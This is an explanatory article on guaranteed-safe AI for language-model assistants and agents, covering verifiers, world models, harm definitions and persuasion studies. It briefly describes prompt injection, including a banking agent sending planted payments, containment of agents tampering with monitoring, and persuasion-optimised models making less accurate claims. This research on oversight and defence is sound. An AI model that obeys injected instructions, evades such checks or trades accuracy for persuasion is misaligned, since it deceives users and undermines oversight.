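# Guaranteed-Safe AI for Language-Model Assistants and General Agents

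## What guaranteed-safe AI asks for and what assistants and agents produce

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about the effects of its behaviour, much as a bridge comes with a load limit and an expected rate of failure. The name dates from a position paper that seventeen researchers published in May 2024. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their AI system is safe, and that testing alone cannot show this.

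Tests find bad behaviour only on the inputs that somebody thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to move from trial and error to calculating risk in the same way.

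Engineers already prove safety properties of aircraft controllers and medical-device software, but most people use AI as a language model that answers questions, gives advice, writes code and increasingly operates other software for them. Researchers disagree about how much of that use a guarantee could cover, and the disagreement depends largely on what the guarantee requires.

### The 2024 definition

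A guaranteed-safe system needs three things besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's output may affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that an output meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

Under this definition, the specification should encode a level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, overapproximating them where feasible.

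In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the AI picks its next action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification $\psi$ assigns to each pair $(\pi, m)$ a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number, typically as a range. The system qualifies if the range lies inside a permitted region. For example, the number might be the probability that a self-driving car kills someone in a year, and the permitted region might be anything under one in a million. The car qualifies if the verifier returns "between zero and one in three million", but not if it returns "between zero and one in a thousand", even if the true probability is zero.

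The definition is fairly flexible about the form of the guarantee and even admits estimates that only converge on the right answer as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least bound how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. The condition on the world model is much harder to satisfy, and its difficulty depends almost entirely on what counts as "relevant". For a rule that a program must never write outside its own folder, very little beyond the file system is relevant, whereas a rule that nobody comes to harm makes everything that can harm people relevant.

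Dalrymple and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of property. Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a translated program returns the same result as the original for every permitted input. With a world model, it can check relations between inputs and outcomes, such as whether a patient who follows a recommendation will avoid a dangerous drug interaction. Their list of applications includes both kinds. For translating code from C to Rust, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis agent, it is "a model of the human body" together with the environmental factors that affect disease. A competent programmer could write down the first model, but nobody has the second.谁Extending the guarantees to a general-purpose assistant would require an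 advance roughly as large as the difference between the two.

The verifier examines the AI's output or policy, so the guarantee holds whether or not anybody can interpret the billions of numerical weights inside the network that produced it. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, described this arrangement as a gate in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI proposes an action, and the action takes effect only after the verifier confirms that the chance of harm is below a threshold. The verifier uses a world model that people can inspect, which is separate from any picture of the world the network may have learned.

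This is a large part of the proposal's appeal, because a network gains nothing by hiding its aims if the check on its output doesn't depend on them. But the check protects only what the specification covers, and it requires trusting the world model, the specification and the verifier instead of the network.

Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original political goal was to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a gate, or "gatekeeper". By May 2026, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme had shifted towards societal resilience and tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts, such as programs and control systems that come with a proof.

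### Guarantees without exact prediction

A safety guarantee does not require predicting the world exactly, as a room heater shows. *HyLTL* (Bresolin, 2013) models a thermostat whose heater is either off or on. While the heater is off, the temperature $x$ falls at the rate $0.2x$. While it is on, the temperature changes at the rate $30 - 0.2x$, which is a rapid rise at room temperature. The thermostat may turn the heater on at any point once the room cools below 19 degrees, and must do so by 17. It may turn the heater off at any point once the room warms above 21, and must do so by 23. The safety specification is that the room always stays between 15 and 25 degrees.

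If the room starts between 17 and 23, its temperature never leaves that band. With the heater off, the temperature can only fall, and the heater cannot stay off below 17. With the heater on, it can only rise, and the heater cannot stay on above 23. The band lies inside the permitted one, which proves that the temperature always stays within the permitted limits.

The proof does not require predicting when the heater will switch. At Bresolin's cooling rate, the heater can stay off for 0.5 to 1.5 units of time in each cycle, so after a few dozen cycles the model permits an enormous variety of histories, and the proof covers all of them. A real thermostat that always switches at 18 and 22 follows one of these histories, so the guarantee holds for it even if its owner never measures the switching points. Bresolin's model is then a sound overapproximation of the real device, meaning that it allows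 everything the device can do and possibly more, so any safety property proved for the model also holds for the device.

The drawback is that some safe systems fail the check. If the specification narrows to the band from 17.5 to 22.5, the real thermostat still complies, but no proof exists because the model contains histories that reach 17 and 23. A sound model can lead a verifier to reject a harmless system, but never to pass a harmful one.

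But a mathematical proof can't establish that a model is sound, because that depends on how the real system behaves. In Bresolin's model, the heater switches instantly. Suppose the real heater takes a tenth of a time unit to switch off. At 23 degrees it is warming the room by about 25 degrees per time unit, so the room reaches 25.5 degrees and exceeds the limit, even though the proof is still valid. The remedy is to widen the model to allow for a delay. If it allows any delay up to a twentieth of a time unit, the range of reachable temperatures grows to roughly 16.8 to 24.3 degrees and the specification still holds, but someone has to make sure that the real delay is that short.

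Bresolin's thermostat is a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The thermostat is safe only if every one of them is safe. *ProbReach* (2014) gives a probabilistic model of nearly the same device. Its thermostat switches at exactly 18 and 22 degrees, but the starting temperature is random, normally distributed with a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. The safety rule here is that the room must never exceed 32 degrees. The room cools from its starting temperature and afterwards never climbs above 22, so it breaks the rule only if it starts above 32, which has a probability of about 2.3%.

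That is more informative than a yes or no, but it depends on the distribution being right. If the true mean is 31, the probability is about 16%, seven times the stated figure. A nondeterministic version would specify only a range of starting temperatures. The rule fails for a range of 27 to 33 degrees but holds for 28 to 31, with no assumption about how often each temperature occurs.

The 2024 definition accommodates both, because its world model returns a set of distributions. A set with one member is an ordinary probabilistic model, and a larger set expresses ignorance about which distribution is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism particularly for modelling people, because they doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable. They propose instead that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the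 verifier clear an output only if it is safe under all of them. As with the heater, a wider set makes the inference safer but lets fewer outputs pass.

### From text to tool calls

An assistant here is a language model whose outputs are mainly text for a person to read. The text may be an explanation, a draft contract, an opinion on a rash or a block of code, and it affects the world only when somebody reads it and acts, or copies the code and runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite harmful advice from a chatbot as an example of something hard to specify.

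Agents also act. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems in which a language model selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a piece of software. The developer first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies its arguments. Examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* include fetching the weather, looking up an account and refunding a lost order. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the model can return the name of the refund tool and an order number instead of prose. The agent framework, which is ordinary software, reads the request, carries it out and passes the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

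Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." This is the most promising fact about agents for anyone who wants a guarantee, because every action passes through conventional code, where a verifier can check it before it takes effect. Where the verifier can go depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic's own servers execute some tools, such as web search, and have usually finished before the developer's software receives the response, so Anthropic would have to run the verifier for those calls.

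The schema guarantees the form of a call but not its consequences. A refund request with one order number has few possible effects. A shell command is also a single argument, but that argument can be any program. Software can compare an email's recipient with a list, but the body is prose for a human reader, like anything else an assistant writes. The browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) clicks and types in the user's own browser, and the effect of a click depends entirely on the page.

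Longer tasks are also harder to guarantee. The evaluation organisation METR found that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR measures length by the time human testers need, and an agent's own running time may be quite different. But a long task can easily involve hundreds of tool calls. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90% after a hundred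 steps and 37% after a thousand. Keeping it at 99% over a thousand steps requires an error rate of at most about one in a hundred thousand.

Agents also read material written by strangers. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as placing instructions in such material to make the model do something its user did not ask for. The attack is possible because the user's trusted instructions and the untrusted data reach the model in the same context, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved. A guarantee for an agent therefore has to hold whatever the agent has read, which amounts to treating the model's next request as nondeterministic, as was done with the thermostat's switching points.

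Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task. But the 2024 definition does not require a guarantee to cover a whole task, and a verifier may check outputs one at a time. One agent might write a paragraph of advice, a patch to a program, a database query and a payment order. Which of these can meet the definition?

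## Sorting an assistant's outputs by what can be proved about them

The answer depends on where harm would arise, because that is the part of the world the model has to describe. Someone who wants a guarantee can start by asking of each output what settles whether it is safe. Four answers cover most of what assistants and agents produce:

- The artifact itself settles it. An artifact is a finished object, such as a program, proof or plan, that somebody can check before anyone uses it. A close enough analysis of a program may show that it never writes outside its own folder.
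- A computer system whose state is known settles it. Whether a payment is safe depends on what the bank and the payer have on record when it goes out.
- A physical process with settled science settles it. Whether a heating plan is safe depends on how fast the building loses heat.
- A person settles it, by what they believe or do after reading. A warning about a drug protects only a patient who understands it and acts on it.

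An output's category depends on the particular worry being considered, so one output can fall into more than one category.

### One day of an accounts assistant

Suppose a small firm uses a language model as its accounts assistant. In one day, the assistant writes a script that totals the month's invoices, pays a supplier, proposes a heating schedule for the office, drafts a letter to a customer who owes money, and advises the owner on tax.

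The script is an artifact. The owner wants it to read only the invoice folder, write only one results file, stay off the network and return the true sum. A verifier can prove all of this from the script's text if it has a model of the programming language, the library functions the script calls and the files the script may read, including damaged ones. It doesn't need a model of what the owner will do with the total.

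The library functions are the difficult part. In *MAGS*, Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had language models write formal models of such functions from their documentation, then proved safety properties of programs against those formal models. All 100 of their short Python programs passed the proof, but only 82 passed a separate set of security tests. Most of the failures were in programs that involved special access rights or several operations running at once, because the formal models left out some of the functions' effects on the computer. All 100 of their programs for graphics chips passed both checks. The main concern there was which parts of a program may read or write which memory, and the formal model covered that. A script that moves and deletes files depends more on the computer system around it than one that only adds numbers.

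Whether paying the supplier is safe depends on records. The same request to pay £1,800 into an account may be correct on Monday and a double payment on Tuesday. The verifier therefore needs the current ledger, the suppliers' account numbers and a description of what the bank does with a request. The firm or its bank holds all of this on its computers, so writing the model is fairly ordinary engineering.

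The choice of rule still matters. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a banking agent under a rule that it may send money only to people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. In 288 trials with malicious instructions planted in text the agent read, the check blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in eight trials the agent sent the planted payment to someone already in the history, which the rule allows. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Comparing each payment with a list of unpaid invoices would probably catch the planted payments, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the list.

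The heating schedule concerns a physical process. Suppose it switches the heating off for twelve hours overnight, and the owner wants the office to stay above 5 degrees to protect the pipes. A room that starts at temperature $T_0$, with the air outside at $T_{\text{out}}$, cools roughly according to

$$T(t) = T_{\text{out}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{out}})\,e^{-kt},$$

where $k$ measures how fast the building loses heat. If the room starts at 19 degrees and it is −5 outside, a building with $k = 0.05$ per hour is still at about 8 degrees in the morning, while a draughtier one with $k = 0.1$ is at about 2. The same physics applies to both buildings. What the verifier needs is a reliable upper limit on $k$ for this office and a lower limit on the temperature outside.

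Engineers can build such models by hand where they know or control the operating environment, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used a model of a robot arm's position and movement to verify programs for 20 tasks. All 20 ran without a collision, though only in a simulator.

Software can check the sum and due date in the letter to the debtor against the ledger. But the letter's effect depends on how the debtor responds to it. It may get the firm paid, frighten somebody who is already in difficulty, or lose the firm a good customer. A model that predicts the effect would have to include the debtor's finances, their opinion of the firm, and their reaction to a stern tone.

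*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to borrowers behind on their payments. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Handing over to humans after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments. The study covered calls rather than letters, but a model of the loan alone could not have predicted the difference in repayment.

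The calculation is the easier of the tax advice's two parts because it can be written as code. *Law And Order* (2026) describes Catala, a language for translating statutes into programs that keep the law's structure of defaults and exceptions. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, paired a language model with a symbolic solver, which works by fixed logical rules, to calculate what a taxpayer owes. A solver can also prove general properties of such a program, such as *Closing the Loop*'s (2026) example that tax owed is never negative. The solver searches for an input that would produce a negative figure, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds for every taxpayer. This is a modest property, since a program that always returned zero would also have it.

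The rest of the advice depends on the owner. Suppose the assistant recommends buying a van before the tax year ends. Its calculation may be right for the figures it received, but the advice may still be bad because the owner never mentioned a plan to close the business in the spring, or thinks "you can deduct the van" means the van is free. A guarantee could cover the figure the assistant quotes, but not what the owner does with it.

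### Boundary properties and content properties

The rule about known payees is a boundary property, which is a safety property about tool calls, their arguments and the system's state that doesn't depend on what any text means. A content property depends on what text means or how it affects the reader.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes the same distinction. It proves that a suitable agent framework can rule out boundary failures whatever the model requests. These failures include sending data to unauthorised network addresses, making irreversible payments, destroying files and tampering with monitoring software. Truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation are out of scope. The survey by Dantas and colleagues is similarly limited. It defines a plan's safety as a logical formula over the agent's actions and the states in which it takes them, and excludes chatbots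 that do no planning.

E-mail belongs in both categories. If the accounts assistant sends the debtor's letter itself, the sending is a boundary event, and software can check the recipient, the attachments and the number of messages already sent that day. It can also measure the length of the body or search it for a word. But whether the letter is honest or threatening is a content property, so an agent can obey every boundary rule and still send an insulting letter to the right person.

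Some worries about content can become boundary properties if the firm accepts a less flexible assistant. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for an airline's customer-service agent. After a cancellation, the software can display a fixed summary instead of one the model writes. It can also keep information about other passengers from reaching the agent, so the agent can't leak it and nobody has to interpret the agent's messages to check. The accounts assistant could likewise use a standard reminder letter with blanks for the name, sum and date. The model would then no longer choose the words, though somebody would have to judge them once and the debtor might still react badly.

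Hong and colleagues also sorted the rules for three kinds of agent, which handled customer service, voice commands in a car, and medical records. They set aside statements that did not constrain the agent's behaviour. Conventional program code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 rules (74%). The others concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a procedure, and matters of judgement.

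One rule, for example, forbade the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Code cannot decide what counts as an explicit request. It could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but that would turn away a customer who writes "I want my money back".

The 74% is not an estimate for assistants in general. The researchers took two of the three sets of rules from benchmarks they chose for their fairly precise rules, and language models generated the third, partly in response to a request for verifiable rules.

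### The eight examples in the 2024 paper

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate their framework with eight applications and propose a world model for each. These models make it fairly easy to sort the applications by what determines whether they are safe, though the paper does not sort them this way.

| Application | Proposed world model | What settles whether the output is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | Constraints on the program's inputs, and what an attacker can do | The artifact |
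| Rebuilding existing software and hardware without bugs | The intended function of the old code, inferred from the code | The artifact, plus somebody's intentions |
| Managing a compute centre | The shared computing system, its tenants and its secured hardware | A computer system |
| Driving a car | Scenarios with the vehicle, the road, the weather and other people | A physical process, plus other road users |
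| Household robots | Layouts of homes, household tasks and limits on the robot | A physical process, plus the people at home |
| Screening DNA and other sequences before synthesis | How molecular structure relates to disease | A physical process, with unsettled science |
| Stabilising the climate | Climate dynamics under various interventions | A physical process, with unsettled science |
| Diagnosing disease and advising on treatment | The human body and environmental factors | A person who reads the advice |

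The two software examples differ in what a verifier can check the new program against. It can compare a translated program with the original. But rebuilding a program without its bugs requires knowing what its programmers meant it to do, and the old code is unreliable evidence of that because it contains the bugs. The specification therefore includes discussions with the people who depend on the software.

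None of the four physical examples rests entirely on settled science. The mechanics of a moving car are well understood, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want models of the people around it and their preferences. They allow a system to combine rigorous models of its engineering with weaker models of its social surroundings. A modeller can also assume limits on what other road users may do, such as that no pedestrian runs faster than a sprinter. Comparable limits on what a reader may conclude from a paragraph are much harder to set.

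DNA screening shows how the choice of specification can move an application from one class to another. In the full example, the system must judge whether a new sequence could help to produce anything harmful, which requires predicting biology. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues include among the easier near-term projects a synthesiser that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". If that means a fixed list of forbidden sequences, a computer only has to compare each order with the list. Drawing up the list still requires knowledge of biology, and the proof does not cover dangerous sequences that the list omits.

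Code translation and medical diagnosis are at opposite ends of the table. A computer runs a translated program as written, so the verifier can examine the same code that will later run. The effect of medical advice depends on a patient, who decides which symptoms to mention, reads the reply and chooses what to do. The proposed world model of the body and its environment includes none of these steps.

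Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost between a language model and the person consulting it. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned one in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. The participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

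The first drop came at least partly from missing information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message left out part of what the model needed. The second drop occurred because participants' answers often omitted a correct condition that the model had already mentioned. The models also suggested many wrong conditions, so participants had to pick out the right ones.

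The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old. Newer ones may well ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, which could narrow both gaps. But a verifier that checked only whether the recommended treatment suits the patient's body would detect neither gap.

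## Why the effects of advice and conversation escape formal models

To detect the losses that Bean and colleagues measured, a verifier would need a world model that includes the patient. Medicine covers only how the patient's actions affect their health, but the model would also have to describe how a reply changes what the patient believes and how that belief affects what they do.

### From a reply to a probability of harm

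Let $t$ be the text of a reply, $b$ what the reader believes after reading it, and $a$ what they then do. The probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid t)=\sum_{b}\sum_{a}P(b\mid t)\,P(a\mid b,t)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a).$$

For each pair of a belief and an action, the formula multiplies three probabilities: that the reader forms the belief, that they then take the action, and that the action harms them. It then adds up the products for all pairs. When the action is taking a dose of medicine, the third probability can often be estimated from pharmacology. The first two depend on things like the reader's education, mood and trust in the assistant, and no science predicts them for an arbitrary piece of text.

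In a conversation, the reader also influences what the assistant writes next. Even if each message could provoke only three reactions, a ten-turn conversation could go 59,049 ways.

Consider a single reply, with invented numbers. An assistant correctly answers a question about the dose of a painkiller, and society accepts at most one case of harm per million replies. Between 0.1% and 5% of readers misread the answer, perhaps by taking the daily maximum as a single dose, and 1% of those who misread it come to harm. Readers who understand it come to no harm. A sound bound has to assume the highest rate of misreading:

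$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005.$$

That is 5 in 10,000, or 500 times the limit, so the verifier blocks a correct answer. Even the lowest rate in the range gives 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit.

The answer passes only if at most one reader in 10,000 misreads it. The developer could write that figure into the model, and the proof would succeed. But if the real rate is higher, the model is unsound and the proof establishes nothing about real readers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, the developer would have to test about 30,000 readers and find no misreadings. The result would apply only to that answer and to readers like those tested.

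The 1% figure is also uncertain, because it has to be the rate of harm among people who misread the answer, and they may well be more confused, in more pain or on more medicines than other patients. If their rate is 3%, the bound triples.

The specification for Bresolin's thermostat left enough margin that the model could allow for a slow heater and still satisfy it. The dosage answer has no such margin, because meeting its limit would require far more precise knowledge of readers than anyone has.

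### The baseline for harm

A nondeterministic model lists what a reader might do, without assigning probabilities, and requires safety in every case. The most cautious list includes everything a reader is physically able to do, but then no answer passes, because someone might read "take one tablet" and swallow the whole packet. Silence fails too, since the reader might do the same after getting no answer. A specification that counts every bad outcome following an output therefore rules out every output, so it needs a baseline for comparison.

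One of the 2024 paper's co-authors, Joseph Halpern, had already helped to develop a formal definition with a baseline. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a situation by a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They give every outcome a utility, meaning a number for how good it is for the person concerned, and they choose a default utility $d$. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

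- The outcome has a utility below $d$.
- Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default distinguishes harming people from merely failing to benefit them. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs but had no reason to expect them, so the default is that he gets none, and Batman has not harmed him. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default is plausibly that he gets them, and keeping them harms him. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, which they consider an advantage because it lets people who disagree about harm see exactly where they disagree.

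The choice of default matters a great deal for advice. Suppose a reply leads someone with chest pain to wait until morning before seeing a doctor, and the delay does lasting damage. The reply harmed them if the default is the result of prompt medical care, but not if the default is what would have happened without the assistant and they would have waited until the weekend and fared worse. The condition about alternatives rules out few cases, because the assistant could have written countless other replies and one of them would probably have led to a better outcome.

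The rival definition in Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares the outcome with what would have followed from a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that the default action can then never count as harmful. They argue that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and causes a rare, severe allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, even if following the guidelines is the default. *Counterfactual harm* replies with cases in which an action leaves someone with lower utility than the default would have, yet few people would call it a harm.

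Making silence the default action would allow only silence to pass. If the model allows readers to respond to any text in any way, it includes a reader who would take the right dose after silence and three times as much after reading the answer. The answer fails because it leaves that reader worse off. For the answer to pass, the modeller must exclude such readers, which requires knowing how people respond to text.

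Both definitions also need equations for what the reader would do after the actual reply and after the alternatives, and nobody can observe the same reader in both situations. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, but expect practical models to have only a few variables. That expectation is reasonable for another of their examples, a self-driving car that must hit either a safety fence or a stationary vehicle, but much less so for a person deciding whether to follow advice about a marriage or a mortgage.

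### A chatbot that never gives harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise much of this difficulty. They say that a robust formal requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm may depend on diverse facts in complicated ways. They add that "harm" is vague, and that people disagree about whether borderline cases count. A causal definition can show where people disagree, but somebody still has to settle the disagreement before a verifier can calculate anything.

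Another option is to forbid only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful. This would remove the need for a separate model of the reader, but checking it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, which is difficult for a black box. It would also give up one of the main attractions of guaranteed-safe AI, which is that nobody has to interpret the network. Even a perfect method of reading beliefs would catch only bad intentions, so an assistant that mistook a lethal dose for a safe one could still recommend it.

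A developer might instead choose a proxy, something that usually goes along with harm and is easier to measure. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proxy may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Readers' judgements can be a poor proxy for whether a text is honest and informative. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected such judgements in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, in which an AI or a human tried to change the other person's mind or win a donation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's sense of having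 learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Optimising a system for either rating would therefore do little to make it accurate.

In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In some conditions, they deliberately optimised the replies for persuasion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would shift the person's opinion most. For open-weight models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points.

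The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. Persuasion was the experimenters' goal, not a proxy for safety. But the result shows that a quality the score leaves out can deteriorate as the score improves, even with fairly simple optimisation.

### How well models predict people

Models of human behaviour have improved a good deal since 2024. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment.

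Binz and colleagues score predictions by the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice people made. Training reduced this score from 0.58 to 0.44, so the typical probability (the geometric mean) rose from 56% to 64%. In an experiment on logical reasoning, a topic they had kept out of the training data, Centaur again did better than the untrained model, but the typical probability was only about 19%. This is progress in psychology, but a guarantee in the dosage example would have to show that at most one reader in 10,000 goes wrong.

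Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether Centaur understands its tasks or exploits superficial statistical cues, and they call its understanding of instructions a fundamental limitation. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Liu and Ding's criticism matters more for a model of readers, whose purpose would be to predict how people understand new wording.

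A newer model, Chiron, predicts the behaviour of both individuals and groups. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chiron's average accuracy for individuals was 0.504 across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. For groups, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of the effects in social science experiments it had not seen. Its average error in the size of an effect was 0.224 standard deviations, which is far below the 1.254 or more of general-purpose models but still about as large as what psychologists conventionally call a small effect (0.2).

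Giving a language model detailed information about a person only slightly improves the accuracy of its predictions about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of their human counterparts. On an accuracy scale where a perfect match scores 1, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

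Part of the error may be unavoidable, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test on the same group, in which the twins were 72% accurate. That was 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own earlier answers, which implies a rate of about 82%.

Simulated populations also vary too little, which is particularly bad for safety bounds. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that independently simulated people cluster on the language model's default answer instead of spreading out as a real population does. In the dosage example, the danger comes from the rare readers who misunderstand, so a simulation that leaves them out makes the answer look safer than it is.

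### How far text can move people

AI has influenced people even though predictions about individuals are poor. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, the humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers.

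Most of the change in attitudes was temporary. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a new donation decision after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect. But a specification still has to cover temporary influence, because someone may sign a contract or take a pill on the day of the conversation.

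Effects on belief can also be a poor guide to effects on action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade a total of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

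With so few conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but their other results support the same conclusion. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for winning signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

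This is why the probability of an action in the harm formula depends on the text as well as on the belief. A message can get people to do something they already favoured without changing their opinion. So even if a verifier could prove that a reply barely changes anyone's beliefs, the reply could still substantially change what they do. Signing a petition is a low-stakes act, and the participants were paid volunteers, so the figures may not carry over to riskier decisions. But a verifier would need to know how such decisions differ, and these experiments do not show that.

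When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Length and delay are boundary properties, so conventional software such as an agent framework could enforce both limits. The limits would probably make an assistant less persuasive, but not harmless. The coached debaters still shifted attitudes by 9.7 points, and a short message can specify a fatal drug dose.

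### Replies to the objection

Proponents mainly answer by modeling people nondeterministically, which works when something other than psychology limits what a reader can do. Suppose a pharmacy dispenses so few tablets that an adult could safely swallow them all at once. If the patient has no other supply, an assistant's answer about dosage is safe however the patient reads it. The proof would then concern the pharmacy's dispensing, and the answer's wording would be irrelevant. Few kinds of advice come with such a limit. Someone who asks about investments, for example, usually has access to their savings.

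Another possible answer is that large populations are predictable even if individuals are not, and there is good evidence for a version of this. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which matched or beat human forecasters.

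But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. Tripling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, and Ye and colleagues note that simulations by general-purpose models do severely exaggerate effects. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking only ten people.

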